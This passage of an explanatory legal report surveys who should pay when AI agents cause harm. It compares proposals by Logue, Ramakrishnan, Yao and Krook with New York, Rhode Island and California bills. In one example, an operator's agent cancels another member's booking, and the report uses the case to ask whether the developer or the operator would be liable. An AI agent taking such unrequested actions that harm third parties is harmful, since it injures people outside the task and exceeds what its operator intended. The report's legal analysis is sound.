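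The forum post proposes extending automatic responsibility to criminal law and, where a crime requires intent, judging the AI's intent. One commenter replied that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches but shouldn't be treated as having bitten the victim. The poster accepted that the law should be more lenient with individuals. The argument for making operators compensate victims doesn't depend on criminal liability and is more persuasive without it.

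### Narrower alternatives

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), Logue proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from AI, regardless of fault. He sets three conditions: the business is best placed to reduce the risk, consumers have too little incentive to avoid it, and the remaining risk is insurable. He would replace lawsuits over such injuries with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation.

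Logue rejects strict liability for financial and legal AI. He argues that investors often lose money at the same time when markets fall, so insurers can't spread the risk, and that an AI adviser would have to guarantee results it can't control. He would still accept it when such a system fails to carry out a transaction properly.

Lost data can fall on either side of this line. One bookkeeper's deleted records are an isolated accident, like a house fire, and an insurer could cover them. But a fault in a popular model could delete thousands of people's records on the same day. It is also unclear which side a home user is on, because she deploys the agent but is the kind of consumer Logue thinks liability won't influence.

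Other proposals keep the negligence requirement but make it easier to prove. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer negligent if the model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. If logs are missing or incomplete, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled them, or require that party to disprove fault. With an installed agent, the operator could be the one who controls the logs.

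These changes would also give companies less reason to avoid gathering evidence. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a company may prefer not to test for a danger if the results could later prove its negligence. Ramakrishnan shares this concern about developers and concludes that lawsuits aren't enough and that regulators or neutral experts must check developers' work.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what |
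|---|---|---|
| The forum post | Whoever deploys the AI, including individuals | Anything they would be liable for if they had done it themselves |
| Krook | Users, people whom agents hire, and developers | Crimes, with different rules for each group |
| Logue | Manufacturers and deployers | Physical injury |
| Ramakrishnan | Careless developers | Physical harm and some financial and emotional harm |
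| Yao | Mainly developers and deployers, sometimes users | Harm by agents, depending on the log |

Critics of wider liability fear it will discourage useful technology. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because norms for AI are still forming. This objection applies more to negligence than to strict liability, because a court applying strict liability doesn't need to decide what reasonable practice is.

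If operators can be liable without being negligent, a large company can treat occasional compensation as a business expense. Some sole traders might stop using agents after reading about one large claim, though nobody has measured how many would.

### Bills in California, New York and Rhode Island

Some state bills would judge an AI system's conduct by the standards for human conduct and hold a developer or business liable for it. New York's A8833 would apply to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), a developer would be strictly liable to an injured non-user if the system did something that would be negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime if a human did it. The developer wouldn't be strictly liable if the user, or an intermediary who modified the model, had intended or reasonably anticipated the conduct.

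The last condition connects the bill to the operator's negligence. If Bird couldn't reasonably have anticipated that his agent would cancel someone's booking, the other member might have a claim against Anthropic, provided a lost place counts as an injury. If he could have anticipated it, Anthropic would not be strictly liable, and the member would have only an ordinary negligence claim.

Rhode Island's H 8052, a similar bill, would cover those who first train an AI system and those who fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). An operator who fine-tunes an open model at home might therefore count as a developer, while one who only writes instructions for an agent probably wouldn't.

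The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) treats a system that merely performs worse than its user expected as a separate matter, if the same conduct by an adult wouldn't be negligent or deliberately wrong. Its earlier *H 5224* (2025) made this "capabilities failure" a defence. For example, an agent might miss an error in a spreadsheet that a careful person could also have missed. The 2025 bill also gave developers a defence if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Courts would then have to find a human job to compare the model with, a problem Ramakrishnan describes.

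New York's S7263 is the bill most likely to affect businesses that run agents. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* quotes its definition of a "proprietor" as anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot used to interact with users. A developer that only licenses its technology to the proprietor is exempt. The bill would bar chatbots from giving advice or taking actions that would be a crime under the state's professional licensing laws if a person did the same. People who suffered losses could sue, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human wouldn't protect the proprietor, according to Mondaq's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*.

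An accountancy firm whose agent answers clients' questions could be a proprietor, but a hobbyist whose agent reads only his own mail probably couldn't. In *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI*, Londoño (2026) objects that the bill would stop people from using AI for legal or medical advice. Because of the exemption, the bill would apply to developers mainly when they run chatbots themselves, although he describes it as a bill about developers.

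California's Section 1714.46, by contrast, bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but doesn't make anyone strictly liable. SB 1106 would define "agentic artificial intelligence" and require the state's emergency services office to consider it when assessing threats. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026) lists no rule about who pays for an agent's acts.

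| Bill | Who would be liable | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| New York A8833 | Developers of very large models | Referred to an Assembly committee on 7 January 2026 |
| New York S7263 | Businesses and others that run chatbots | Left a Senate committee on 4 March 2026 and reached the Senate floor |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Developers of large models | Died on 20 June 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Those who train or fine-tune an AI system | Referred to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 February 2026 |
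| California SB 1106 | Nobody, because it only defines agents and covers risk assessment | Passed the Senate 39–0; Assembly committee hearing on 1 July 2026 |
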